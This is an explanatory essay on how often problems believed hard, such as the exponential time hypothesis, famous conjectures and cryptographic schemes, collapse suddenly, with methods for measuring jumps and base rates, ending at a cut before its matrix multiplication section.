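# How often problems believed hard fall suddenly, and what this implies for jumps in AI

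## What does it mean for a hard problem to collapse, and how can a jump be measured?

Mathematicians and computer scientists call a problem hard when capable people have worked on it for a long time and found either no solution or only slow ones. Cryptographers rely on such problems staying hard to keep encryption and digital signatures secure, and theorists derive other results from the assumption that certain problems have no fast algorithm. Occasionally a hard problem *collapses*, meaning that its difficulty ends abruptly through a proof, a much faster algorithm or the breaking of a cryptographic scheme.

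The problem 3-SAT collapsed in October 2026. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but their running time was still exponential, meaning that it multiplied by a fixed factor with each added variable. Since 2005, each improvement to the best factor had come in the fourth decimal digit or later. Many theorists relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that no method could avoid exponential growth. On 16 October an internal research model at the AI company Anthropic, working without human input, found an algorithm that avoids it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared eleven days later, with the result formalised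 in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI announced an independent refutation of ETH the same week.

### Conjectures, algorithms and ciphers

"Hard" can describe three situations. One is the unproved conjecture, a precise statement that nobody has proved or refuted. The difficulty is in finding an argument, not in how long a computation takes to run. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous example until November 2026, when Anthropic released a proof of a generalised version, as Aaronson noted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A correct proof or counterexample settles a conjecture permanently.

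A computational problem can be hard even when we know a way to solve it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking every group of 300 would work, but a network of a million people contains more than 10^1185 such groups, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Because these problems would fall together, the failure to find a fast algorithm for any of them is closer to one piece of evidence that they are hard than to tens of thousands.

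Cryptographers design schemes to be hard to break. They pick a problem, fix the size of the keys and publish an estimate of the work an attacker would need. ETH concerned only the worst instances of 3-SAT, but a scheme needs nearly every randomly generated key to resist attack. Breaking a scheme is also different from breaking the problem it rests on. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum cryptography (schemes meant to resist attack by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones). SIKE's co-inventor David Jao, quoted in The Hacker News (2022), said the attack had broken SIDH, the problem on which SIKE rests. This also broke B-SIDH, another scheme built on SIDH. As far as Jao knew, it did not directly affect CSIDH and SQIsign, which come from the same branch of mathematics but do not use SIDH. So the number of collapses here depends on whether we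 count problems or schemes.

### Running time in theory and in practice

Computer scientists describe an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the input, n. If the running time is polynomial, such as n^3, doubling the input multiplies the work by a fixed factor, in this case eight. If it is exponential, such as 2^n, adding one unit of input doubles the work. Quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. Subexponential time is a broader category that covers running times such as 2^(√n), where the exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows. The new 3-SAT algorithms are subexponential.

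The table gives the number of steps for one formula of each type, in powers of two and with logarithms to base 2.

| Running time | Formula | n = 16 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^3 | 2^12 | 2^24 | 2^30 | 2^60 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log n) | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^100 | 2^400 |
| Subexponential | 2^(√n) | 2^4 | 2^16 | 2^32 | 2^1,024 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 2^16 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,048,576 |

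A machine that performs 2^30 (about a billion) operations a second would take roughly 540 years to perform 2^64 operations.

The formulas' order differs between columns. At n = 256 the subexponential formula gives the smallest number in the table, well below the polynomial. It overtakes the polynomial a little before n = 1,000, and the quasi-polynomial only at n = 65,536. The class names describe asymptotic speed, which is speed once n is large enough. The theory doesn't limit how much this can differ from practical speed, which is speed at the sizes people actually encounter.

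With 3-SAT they are about as far apart as they could be. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, quotes Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's theorem, which states that for any fixed ε > 0 there is an algorithm whose running time is 2^(εn) times a polynomial factor. The size and degree of that factor depend on ε, and the statement does not limit either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size at which its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even for the better of the paper's two versions, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses. Any input that fits in a computer's memory is far smaller, so on every such input the algorithm still tries all the settings.

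An algorithm like this, which is faster in theory but only for inputs too large to occur, is called a *galactic algorithm*. Its discovery can still matter a lot to theorists, because every result that assumed ETH now rests on a false assumption. Some impractical methods also become practical later. Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data, in 1960. Decoding them was too expensive on the hardware of the time, and engineers adopted them widely only after they were rediscovered in 1996.

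### Hardness as the absence of a known method

A single fast algorithm shows that a problem is easy, but showing that a problem is hard requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers have done this for essentially no problem of practical use without relying on an unproved assumption. Instead, they rely on a history of failed attempts and on reductions, which are proofs that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another. If a reduction shows that a fast way to break a new scheme would yield a fast way to solve an old, well-studied problem, then the evidence that the old problem is hard also supports the scheme's security. The reduction adds no evidence that the old problem itself is hard.

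Events after October 2026 illustrate how little a history of failed attempts can establish. Within about a month of the first refutations, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, it is 18 pages long. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem but credit the main ideas to themselves. They also had the large advantage of knowing that ETH was false. Still, a fairly short refutation had existed all along, though years without one had looked like evidence that there was none.

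Some limits have been proved, and no later discovery can overturn a correct proof. Two important ones date from November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s about the permanent. The permanent of a square table of numbers has the same formula as the determinant, but without the minus signs. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic showed that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial. OpenAI also released a proof, partly checked by computer, that the number of steps in the fastest possible matrix multiplication grows as n^(9/4). In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,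 and Not 2*, Maier (2026) contrasts this result with the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

Even so, a proved limit may be far below what the best known method takes. Aaronson points out that the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n operations. If n = 1,000 and c = 1, the proof guarantees only that at least about 3 million operations are needed, while that method takes about 2^1,000. The gap between those two numbers is hardness of the ordinary, unproved kind, and a better algorithm could remove much of it.

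### Measuring a jump

The *size of a jump* is how far a result moved beyond the previous best. Where a record has a history, the natural unit is years of past progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this unit in a study of technological trends, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the old record

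AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years earlier progress arrives than the past trend predicted. In its example, the old record is 600 units, progress has run at 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years a discontinuity, and one of at least 100 years a large discontinuity. It uses "robust" only for clear departures from an established trend, because it is unsurprising when a point misses a line drawn through sparse or erratic data.

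The size of the jump depends on the shape assumed for the past trend. If the record in the example had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which also starts at 2 units a year, the jump would be 81 years instead of 95. Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a field that stalls for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once scores zero. The method also breaks down when the past rate of progress is close to zero. Between 2021 and 2026, the best factor for 3-SAT went from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. Subexponential time means a factor arbitrarily close to 1, and getting there at that pace would have taken about 96 million years. That figure mostly reflects how slow the previous five years were. For results like this, it is more informative to give the running-time class before and after, and the input size at which the new method becomes faster than the old one.

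For cryptographic schemes, the unit is the bit. A *security level* of n bits means that an attacker needs about 2^n operations, so each lost bit halves the work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on the signature scheme HAWK that cut the expected number of operations for its small version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38. This loss of 26 bits reduces the attacker's work by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. On the imaginary machine above, 540 years become four minutes. The attack still takes exponential time, so a comparison of running-time classes would show no change. A loss in bits must also be stated with a key size, since an attack that removes a fixed share of the exponent removes more bits from a large key than from a small one.

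*Prior warning* is public evidence, before a collapse, that it might come, such as partial results, successful attacks on special cases, or recorded expert doubts. One can measure how long before the collapse the evidence appeared and how directly it pointed to what happened. But such evidence is easy to overrate in hindsight. Before the attack on HAWK, researchers had proved that an efficient method for finding a certain symmetry in the scheme's underlying structure would permit an attack, and had left open whether anyone could find such a method. That looks like a warning now, but to know how much it was worth at the time, one would have to count the schemes that had a similar open question and remain unbroken.

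### Rates, and the cases that go missing

A *base rate* is how often an event happens in a defined group of cases, called the *reference class*, which includes cases where the event did not happen. For problems that stand for years before they fall, the *hazard rate* is often more useful. This is the chance that a problem still standing falls in the next year, and it can be estimated by dividing the number of collapses by the total number of years that all the problems in the class were exposed to attack.

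Suppose someone follows 40 problems for 25 years and 10 of them fall, on average halfway through. The 30 survivors contribute 750 problem-years of observation and the other 10 contribute 125. Ten collapses in 875 problem-years give a hazard rate of about 1.1 percent a year. If that rate holds, a problem standing today has about an 11 percent chance of falling within ten years. But the rate may well change. Better tools raise it, while the easier problems tend to fall early, which lowers it by leaving a harder set behind.

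A single scheme's long survival is weaker evidence of security than people tend to assume. If its true hazard rate were 14 percent a year, it would still have a 5 percent chance of lasting twenty years, so twenty unbroken years cannot comfortably rule out a rate that high. Pooling many schemes narrows the range, but only if they resemble one another, and the estimate then depends on the choice of reference class. HAWK belongs among lattice-based schemes, among candidates still under review and among all signature schemes ever published, and these groups may break at different rates.

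Lists of famous collapses lack the exposure needed to calculate how often problems collapse, because they leave out the problems that stood. Ten collapses would be half of 20 problems but only one in 200 of 2,000, and the list would be the same in both cases. These lists also overrepresent sudden collapses, since a surprising fall attracts more attention than a scheme that loses a bit or two of security every few years until its users move on.

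AI Impacts acknowledges this weakness in its data. The group deliberately looked for discontinuities, describes its cases as probably "heavily skewed" towards them, and did not set out to measure how often they occur in a well-specified reference class. It gathered around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty on its website, and some by searching for images of abrupt graphs. About fifty suggested trends remained unexamined or unfinished. Grace (2020) reports ten events behind large, robust discontinuities across 37 trends, but because of how the trends were selected, dividing ten by 37 does not give a base rate for technology in general.

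The remedy is to take cases from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, and to follow every entry. In cryptography, standards competitions provide such lists. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for new signature schemes, it publishes the candidates before anyone knows which will break, and the schemes that hold stay on the list along with those that fail.

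## How often were famous mathematical conjectures settled before AI, and with what warning?

Mathematicians usually record who posed a conjecture and when, and proofs and counterexamples have dates too, so it is possible to estimate how often conjectures are settled. In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when it was resolved, if it had been. The group updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports a half-life of roughly a century, which means that about half of the conjectures open today should still be open in a hundred years.

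Bergal gives the number of conjectures only in an accompanying spreadsheet, but an earlier study gives an idea of the scale. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) started from the roughly 160 entries on Wikipedia's list of conjectures and could date 144 of them. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of these, and 84 were open.

### A half-life of about a century

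Counting only solved conjectures makes conjectures look easier than they are. In New Scientist in 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems and no unsolved ones to estimate that P versus NP had about a 50 percent chance of being solved by 2024.

AI Impacts instead used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics for studies that end while some patients are still alive. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method takes all the conjectures that reached that age unsolved and calculates the fraction that stayed open. Multiplying the fractions up to a given age gives the estimated share still open at that age. Suppose ten conjectures reach the age of 20 and someone then solves one, leaving 90 percent open. Of the other nine, three are still open but less than 50 years old, so only six reach 50. If someone solves one of those six at that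 age, five-sixths stay open, and the estimated share falls to 75 percent (90 percent times five-sixths). The three younger conjectures count as open at 20, without any assumption about whether they will still be open at 50.

The resulting curve is close to an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. The hazard rate is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the half-life, so a half-life of 100 years gives about 0.7 percent a year, and 117 years gives about 0.6 percent, or 1 in 170. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on when human-level AI might arrive, gives the lower rate.

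An exponential decline means that open conjectures are settled at the same rate whatever their age. A conjecture posed five years ago and one posed three hundred years ago both have about a 6 percent chance of being settled in the next decade. Age is therefore little help in predicting when a conjecture will be settled, and an old one is neither overdue nor shown to be hopeless. Very long waits are also unremarkable, since with a half-life of 117 years, about one conjecture in eight would stay open for at least 357 years, as Fermat's Last Theorem did.

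Hisano and Sornette's forecast for P versus NP seems to include four decades that the problem had already survived. They fitted a solution rate of 1 percent a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. From this rate and the growth in the number of mathematicians, they estimated a 41 percent chance of a solution by 2024. But a constant rate of 1 percent a year also gives 41 percent for the whole period from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. For a problem still open in 2012, the same rate gives only an 11 percent chance of a solution by 2024.

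### Biases in the lists

The 0.6 percent rate applies to conjectures that people remember, and Bergal points out that memory is selective. Some conjectures may be notable because they are especially hard, which would make the rate too low for conjectures in general. Other biases raise the rate, because people are perhaps more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and a recent solution attracts attention. There is also little data for the longest waiting times.

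Hisano and Sornette found signs of the first bias in their own data. Their model fitted the waiting times poorly until they removed every conjecture with a wait under 20 years. They concluded that the list was probably missing many conjectures that had lasted between a few years and a few decades. Mathematicians pose and settle such conjectures all the time, but few of the conjectures get a Wikipedia entry.

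Leaving out the easy cases can greatly change the estimate. If half of all new conjectures are easy, with a 5 percent chance of being settled each year, and half are hard, with a 0.2 percent chance, the average rate starts at 2.6 percent a year. After 50 years, most of the easy ones would be settled, and the average rate for the rest would be 0.6 percent. An estimate based only on conjectures that had lasted 50 years would miss the faster early period.

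The effort going into mathematics has changed too. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year between 1850 and 2000, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If doubling the number of mathematicians doubled the share of open problems solved each year, the hazard rate would have roughly tripled every 55 years. There is little sign of this. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from formulation to proof, but their sample excludes conjectures that are still open, so it can't show whether the rate rose.

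The constant rate is itself an assumption, which the data allow but do not establish. Hisano and Sornette tried four kinds of distribution, including ones in which the rate changes with age, and could not tell which fit best. They chose the exponential, which has a constant rate, because it was the simplest.

Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up a test of a rival model, Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a 1 in (n + 2) chance of being settled in the next year. That chance is 4.5 percent for a 20-year-old conjecture and about 0.6 percent for a 170-year-old one, so the rule gives young conjectures a much higher chance than a constant rate of 0.6 percent a year does, but gives old ones a similar chance. Sempere applied the rule to 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia and predicted, with 90 percent confidence, that between 23 and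 40 would be settled within ten years. The constant rate predicts about 12. Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, but AI has since begun to settle conjectures, so the later counts will not measure what human mathematicians would have done alone.

The update to the AI Impacts data may also have missed some solved conjectures. In a forum discussion of this test, Sempere could find no conjecture in the data with a proof dated between 2014 and 2020. With 84 open conjectures and a rate of 0.6 percent a year, we would expect about three solutions in six years, and the chance of seeing none would be only about one in twenty.

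### Lists drawn up in advance

Lists published before the outcomes were known avoid much of this selection. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives counts for several of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had AI agents collect the data and warns that mistakes probably remain. The table uses its counts up to the end of 2025, before AI solved any problem on these lists. The last column divides the number of settled problems by the total number of years that the problems on the list were open, added together. This calculation assumes that the settled problems were settled halfway through the period on average, except for the one settled Millennium problem, whose date is known.

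| List | Problems | Settled by end of 2025 | Approximate rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert, 1900 | 28, counting sub-questions | 12 | 0.4–0.7% |
| Stephen Smale, 1998 | 18 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Ben Green, 2018 | 101 | 13 | 2% |

The range for Hilbert's list is wide because nine of the 28 entries are vague, disputed or only partly resolved. Counting them as open gives the lower figure, and leaving them out gives the higher one.

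The first three rates are close to the AI Impacts estimate, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. A single solved Millennium problem is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 3.6 percent a year. The lists also overlap, with the Poincaré conjecture on both Smale's list and the Millennium list, and the Riemann hypothesis on all three.

Green's list, by contrast, is a working list that Green revises, with problems from a few areas, mainly number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Most of its problems are much less famous than Hilbert's, and they were settled at about three times the AI Impacts rate. We would expect this if conjectures become famous by staying open. A reasonable estimate of the rate before AI is 0.5 to 1 percent a year for the most famous conjectures, and it was probably higher for good research problems in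 general.

The rate at which problems are settled may fall as the easier ones are solved. Researchers had settled 13 of the 78 computational geometry problems in the Open Problems Project by 2010, and have settled only four more since. METR could not find out when each problem joined the list, so these numbers do not give a proper rate.

### How five conjectures fell

The rate at which conjectures are settled doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the breakthroughs. The five famous cases below were chosen to differ in how much warning there was, so their proportions don't show how common warning is. Proofs have no trend line from which to calculate a jump in years, so the last two columns compare the best earlier result with the breakthrough.

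| Problem | Open | Earlier public step | Best result before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637–1994 (357 years) | Link to another conjecture, 1986 | Exponents up to 4 million | Every exponent |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904–2003 (99 years) | Hamilton's programme, from 1982 | Special cases | Every case |
| Bounded gaps between primes | 1849–2013 (164 years) | Conditional proof, 2005 | No finite bound | 70 million |
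| Cap set problem | 1987–2016 (29 years) | Proof of a related case, days earlier | Slightly below 3^n/n | Below 2.756^n |
| Sensitivity conjecture | 1992–2019 (27 years) | Reduction to a question about cubes, 1992 | Exponential bound | Fourth-power bound |

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For centuries mathematicians proved this for one exponent, or one family of exponents, at a time. The successful approach came from another part of number theory, the study of elliptic curves, in which y² equals a cubic expression in x. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey noticed that a solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve so strange that it seemed to contradict the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which pairs every elliptic curve with a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Ken Ribet confirmed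 the contradiction in 1986, building on work by Jean-Pierre Serre. After that, proving a large part of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would also prove Fermat's claim.

Everyone in the field knew this, but many thought the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was out of reach. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in June 1993. A reviewer found a gap, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor in September 1994. His central step was a new result built from existing theory. He showed that, under suitable conditions, if a small part of a curve's arithmetic matches a modular form, then the whole curve does. The likely route to a proof was publicly known eight years ahead, but there was no public sign of when the proof would come, partly because Wiles kept quiet.

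The Poincaré conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite and have no edge. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether such a space must be a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, a process that gradually evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through metal. He used it to prove the conjecture for spaces whose curvature is positive in a certain sense. For other spaces, the flow could pinch parts of the space until the equations broke down. Hamilton proposed cutting out the pinched parts and restarting the flow, but he could not rule out some kinds of pinching for which this would not work.

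Grigori Perelman solved the problem in three papers posted online in 2002 and 2003. He found a quantity, related to entropy in physics, that never decreases during the flow, and used it to exclude the troublesome cases. This was a new idea within a twenty-year-old programme. The jump was larger than the conjecture required, because the papers proved William Thurston's geometrisation conjecture, which describes all finite three-dimensional spaces without an edge.

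Yitang Zhang's theorem on prime numbers surprised people more. The average gap between primes near a large number N is about the natural logarithm of N, so it grows without limit. But Alphonse de Polignac conjectured in 1849 that every even gap occurs infinitely often. Nobody had proved this for even one gap until 2013, when Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by less than 70 million. It follows that at least one gap below that size occurs infinitely often.

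Zhang's theorem had a fairly direct precursor. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım showed that a bound would follow from slightly better knowledge of how evenly the primes up to N spread among the possible remainders on division by q. A theorem from 1965 guaranteed an even spread, on average, for q up to about the square root of N, or N to the power 1/2. Raising that exponent by any fixed amount, however small, would give a bound, but experts tried and got stuck. Zhang reached 1/2 + 1/584 by considering only values of q without large prime factors, which was enough for the argument. He combined and strengthened existing tools rather than bringing in one from another field. The bound then fell quickly. An online collaboration lowered it to 4,680 within months, James Maynard reached 600 by a different method in November 2013, and it stood at 246 in 2014.

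The cap set problem can be explained with the card game Set, whose 81 cards each have four features with three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. At most 20 cards can be laid out without a "set" among them. With n features there are 3^n cards, and a cap set is any collection that contains no "set". In 1987 Péter Frankl, Ronald Graham and Vojtěch Rödl asked whether the largest cap set has at most c^n cards for some constant c below 3. The best upper bounds stayed close to 3^n/n for two decades. In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach solved a version with four values for each feature, and within days Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt independently adapted their method to solve the original problem. For a thousand features, the new bound lowered the upper limit on a cap set's share of the cards from 0.2 percent,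 set by a 1995 bound, to less than one part in 10^36.

The argument fits in a few pages. Let the three values of each feature be 0, 1 and 2, with arithmetic done using remainders on division by 3. Three different cards a, b and c then form a "set" exactly when a + b + c = 0 on every feature. Let P be a polynomial of low degree that equals zero on every card outside the cap set. Consider a table with one row and one column for each card in the cap set, and with P(−a−b) where row a meets column b. If a and b are different, the card −a−b completes a "set" with them, so it lies outside the cap set and the entry is zero. Only entries on the diagonal can be non-zero, so the number of independent rows equals the number of cards in the cap set on which P is not zero. Because P has low degree, P(−a−b) splits into a limited number of terms, which keeps the number of independent rows small. If the cap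 set were too large, one could choose P to be non-zero on more of its cards than this limit allows.

Mathematicians had long used similar polynomial arguments, and in 2008 Zeev Dvir settled another well-known problem in finite geometry with one. Most progress on cap sets had come slowly, through Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. The earlier bounds gave no indication that a different, much simpler method would work.

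The sensitivity conjecture is about functions that take n bits and return one bit. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its block sensitivity is the same count for non-overlapping groups of bits, with each group flipped together. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured in 1992 that block sensitivity never exceeds a fixed power of sensitivity, though the known bounds were exponential. In the same year Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial showed that the conjecture would follow if, whenever more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube are picked, some picked corner must have many picked neighbours. Hao Huang proved the conjecture in July 2019 by showing that some picked corner must have at least √n picked neighbours. In a million dimensions that is 1,000 neighbours, while the best earlier result guaranteed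 only about 10.

Huang's proof takes about two pages. Two corners of the cube that are two steps apart have exactly two shortest routes between them. Huang gave each edge a plus or minus sign so that the two routes cancel, and wrote the signs in a table with a row and a column for every corner. Multiplying the table by itself leaves only the trips to a neighbour and back, n from each corner. Half of the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain vectors) must therefore be √n and the other half −√n. Picking more than half the corners and keeping only their rows and columns leaves a smaller table with an eigenvalue of at least √n, by a nineteenth-century theorem of Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Some row of the smaller table must then have at least √n non-zero entries, which means that some picked corner has at least √n picked neighbours.

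The choice of signs was the clever part, and the other tools were standard linear algebra. Gotsman and Linial's reduction had been public for 27 years, so in one sense the route to a proof was as visible as it was for Fermat's Last Theorem, but that did not make a proof any more predictable in 2019 than in 1999 or 2039. Other public routes have not yet led to proofs, such as the programme for attacking P versus NP that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni published in 2001.

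## How suddenly have algorithms for hard computational problems improved?

Unlike a conjecture, which is settled once, an algorithm can be improved many times. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) compiles the broadest record of such improvements, including problems for which nobody found a better algorithm. It covers 113 families of algorithms, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. All the algorithms in a family give exact solutions to the same problem, and a new one counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case running time for large inputs.

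### A sample that includes the failures

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because the running time fell from exponential to polynomial. For inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15 percent a year, and only 30 percent of families improved faster than computer hardware.

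These yearly averages hide long stretches without improvement. After its first algorithm, a family had only 1.44 improvements on average, and Sherry and Thompson describe the improvements as large but infrequent, unlike the smooth progress of hardware. Improvements were most common early on. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known, or a chance of about 4 percent a year for each family. The share fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as fast as possible, or because the easier ideas had run out.

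The study also allows a rough estimate of how often exponential problems become polynomial. About 35 families started with an exponential algorithm, and about 15 families make up the 14 percent with extreme gains. If all 15 came from the 35, and if the families had been studied for an average of 40 years, which the study does not report, the hazard rate would be about 1.4 percent a year. The rate is probably lower for problems that experts believed to be hard. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, and replacing it with the first carefully designed algorithm is much easier than solving a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. Textbooks may also favour problems that have good algorithms.

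Most of these improvements were usable. To check whether large constant factors cancelled out the gains, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and found no general tendency for the constants to grow. Matrix multiplication is the best-known exception.

### Five famous steps

The five famous cases in the table differ a lot in how much warning preceded them and how much practical effect they had. The formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors. In them, n is the number of variables for linear programming, digits or bits for the three number problems, and vertices for graph isomorphism.

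| Problem | Best before | New running time | Warning | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 1979 | 2^n | n^6 × length of the input | Fast in practice since 1947 | None directly, but a usable successor in 1984 |
| Factoring on a quantum computer, 1994 | 2^(n^(1/3)) | n^3 | A related quantum algorithm shortly before | A move to new encryption, decades later |
| Primality testing, 2002 | n^(log log n) | n^12, later n^6 | Fast randomised tests since the 1970s | None |
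| Discrete logarithms in small characteristic, 2013 | 2^(n^(1/3)) | n^(log n) | A smaller speed-up four months earlier | Some encryption schemes became unsafe |
| Graph isomorphism, 2015 | 2^(√(n log n)) | 2^((log n)^3) | Fast programs since 1981 | None |

Linear programming means maximising a quantity such as profit under limits on things like labour and materials, where every relationship is linear. The allowed solutions form a many-sided solid, and George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves along its edges from corner to corner. The method is fast in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed examples with n variables in which it visits all 2^n corners. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time. It encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and tests the centre. If the centre violates a limit, all the solutions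 lie on one side of it, so the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around that half and repeats.

Soviet mathematicians had developed the ellipsoid method earlier in the 1970s for a wider class of problems, and Khachiyan showed that for linear programs the number of repetitions stays polynomial. Another hint that linear programming might be solvable in polynomial time was that every optimal solution comes with a short proof that nothing better exists, which is unusual for a hard problem. In practice the ellipsoid method was slower than simplex. Five years after Khachiyan's result, Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial method that could compete with simplex.

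Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm can factor a large number N, but only on a quantum computer. When the successive powers of another number are divided by N, the remainders eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle usually reveals a factor of N. An ordinary computer takes too long to find that length when N is large. A quantum computer can process many powers in superposition and use interference to pick out the cycle. Shor got the idea from a similar speed-up that Daniel Simon had just found for an artificial problem, so others had little time to react to Simon's result before Shor's followed. No quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm on such numbers existed in 1994, so cryptographers had decades to prepare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called for post-quantum schemes in 2016.

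The jump in primality testing was the smallest and came with the most warning. By 1980 computers could test large numbers quickly with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random choices. A composite number passes each round with a probability of at most one in four, so the chance that it passes 40 rounds is below one in 10^24. It was still unknown whether a polynomial-time method could work without randomness or unproved assumptions. A 1983 method came close, with a running time whose exponent was proportional to log log n, where n is the number of digits. For a 1,000-digit number, log log n is only about 2.

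In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that primality can be tested in polynomial time without randomness. They started from the old fact that, if a and N share no factor, the matching coefficients of (x + a)^N and x^N + a leave the same remainders on division by N exactly when N is prime. Writing out all N + 1 coefficients would take far too long. They showed that it is enough to compare the much shorter polynomials left as remainders on division by x^r − 1, for a suitable small r and a modest number of values of a. Programmers still use randomised tests because they are faster.

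Algorithms for discrete logarithms in some finite fields improved suddenly in 2013. In a finite field, raising a number g to the power x is easy, but recovering x from the result is believed to be hard, and many encryption schemes depend on this. Fields of small characteristic are built on arithmetic modulo a small prime such as 2 or 3. For these fields, the 1/3 in the exponent of the best known running time dated from 1984. Antoine Joux reduced it to 1/4 in February 2013, and in June Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé announced a quasi-polynomial method. It repeatedly breaks an element of the field into many simpler ones of half the degree. This takes only about log n halvings, which accounts for the log n in the new exponent.

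Computations advanced as quickly as the theory. The record for discrete logarithms in fields of characteristic 2 had stayed near 613 bits since 2005, but by May 2013 it had reached 6,168 bits, in a field whose structure suited the new methods. Cryptographers abandoned schemes that used such fields. Discrete logarithms in fields of large prime size and on most elliptic curves remained as hard as before.

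Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. László Babai's 2015 algorithm for testing this improved the bound on the running time for general graphs for the first time in 32 years. Experts had long suspected that the problem was easier than the old bound suggested. Since 1981, Brendan McKay's program nauty had handled almost all graphs that arise in practice, and in 1987 theorists showed that graph isomorphism is very unlikely to be among the hardest problems in its class. Harald Helfgott found an error in Babai's proof in January 2017, and Babai repaired it within days. If we set the constants in the table's formulas to 1, the new bound is smaller than the old one only for graphs with more than about 6 million vertices.

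### Matrix multiplication

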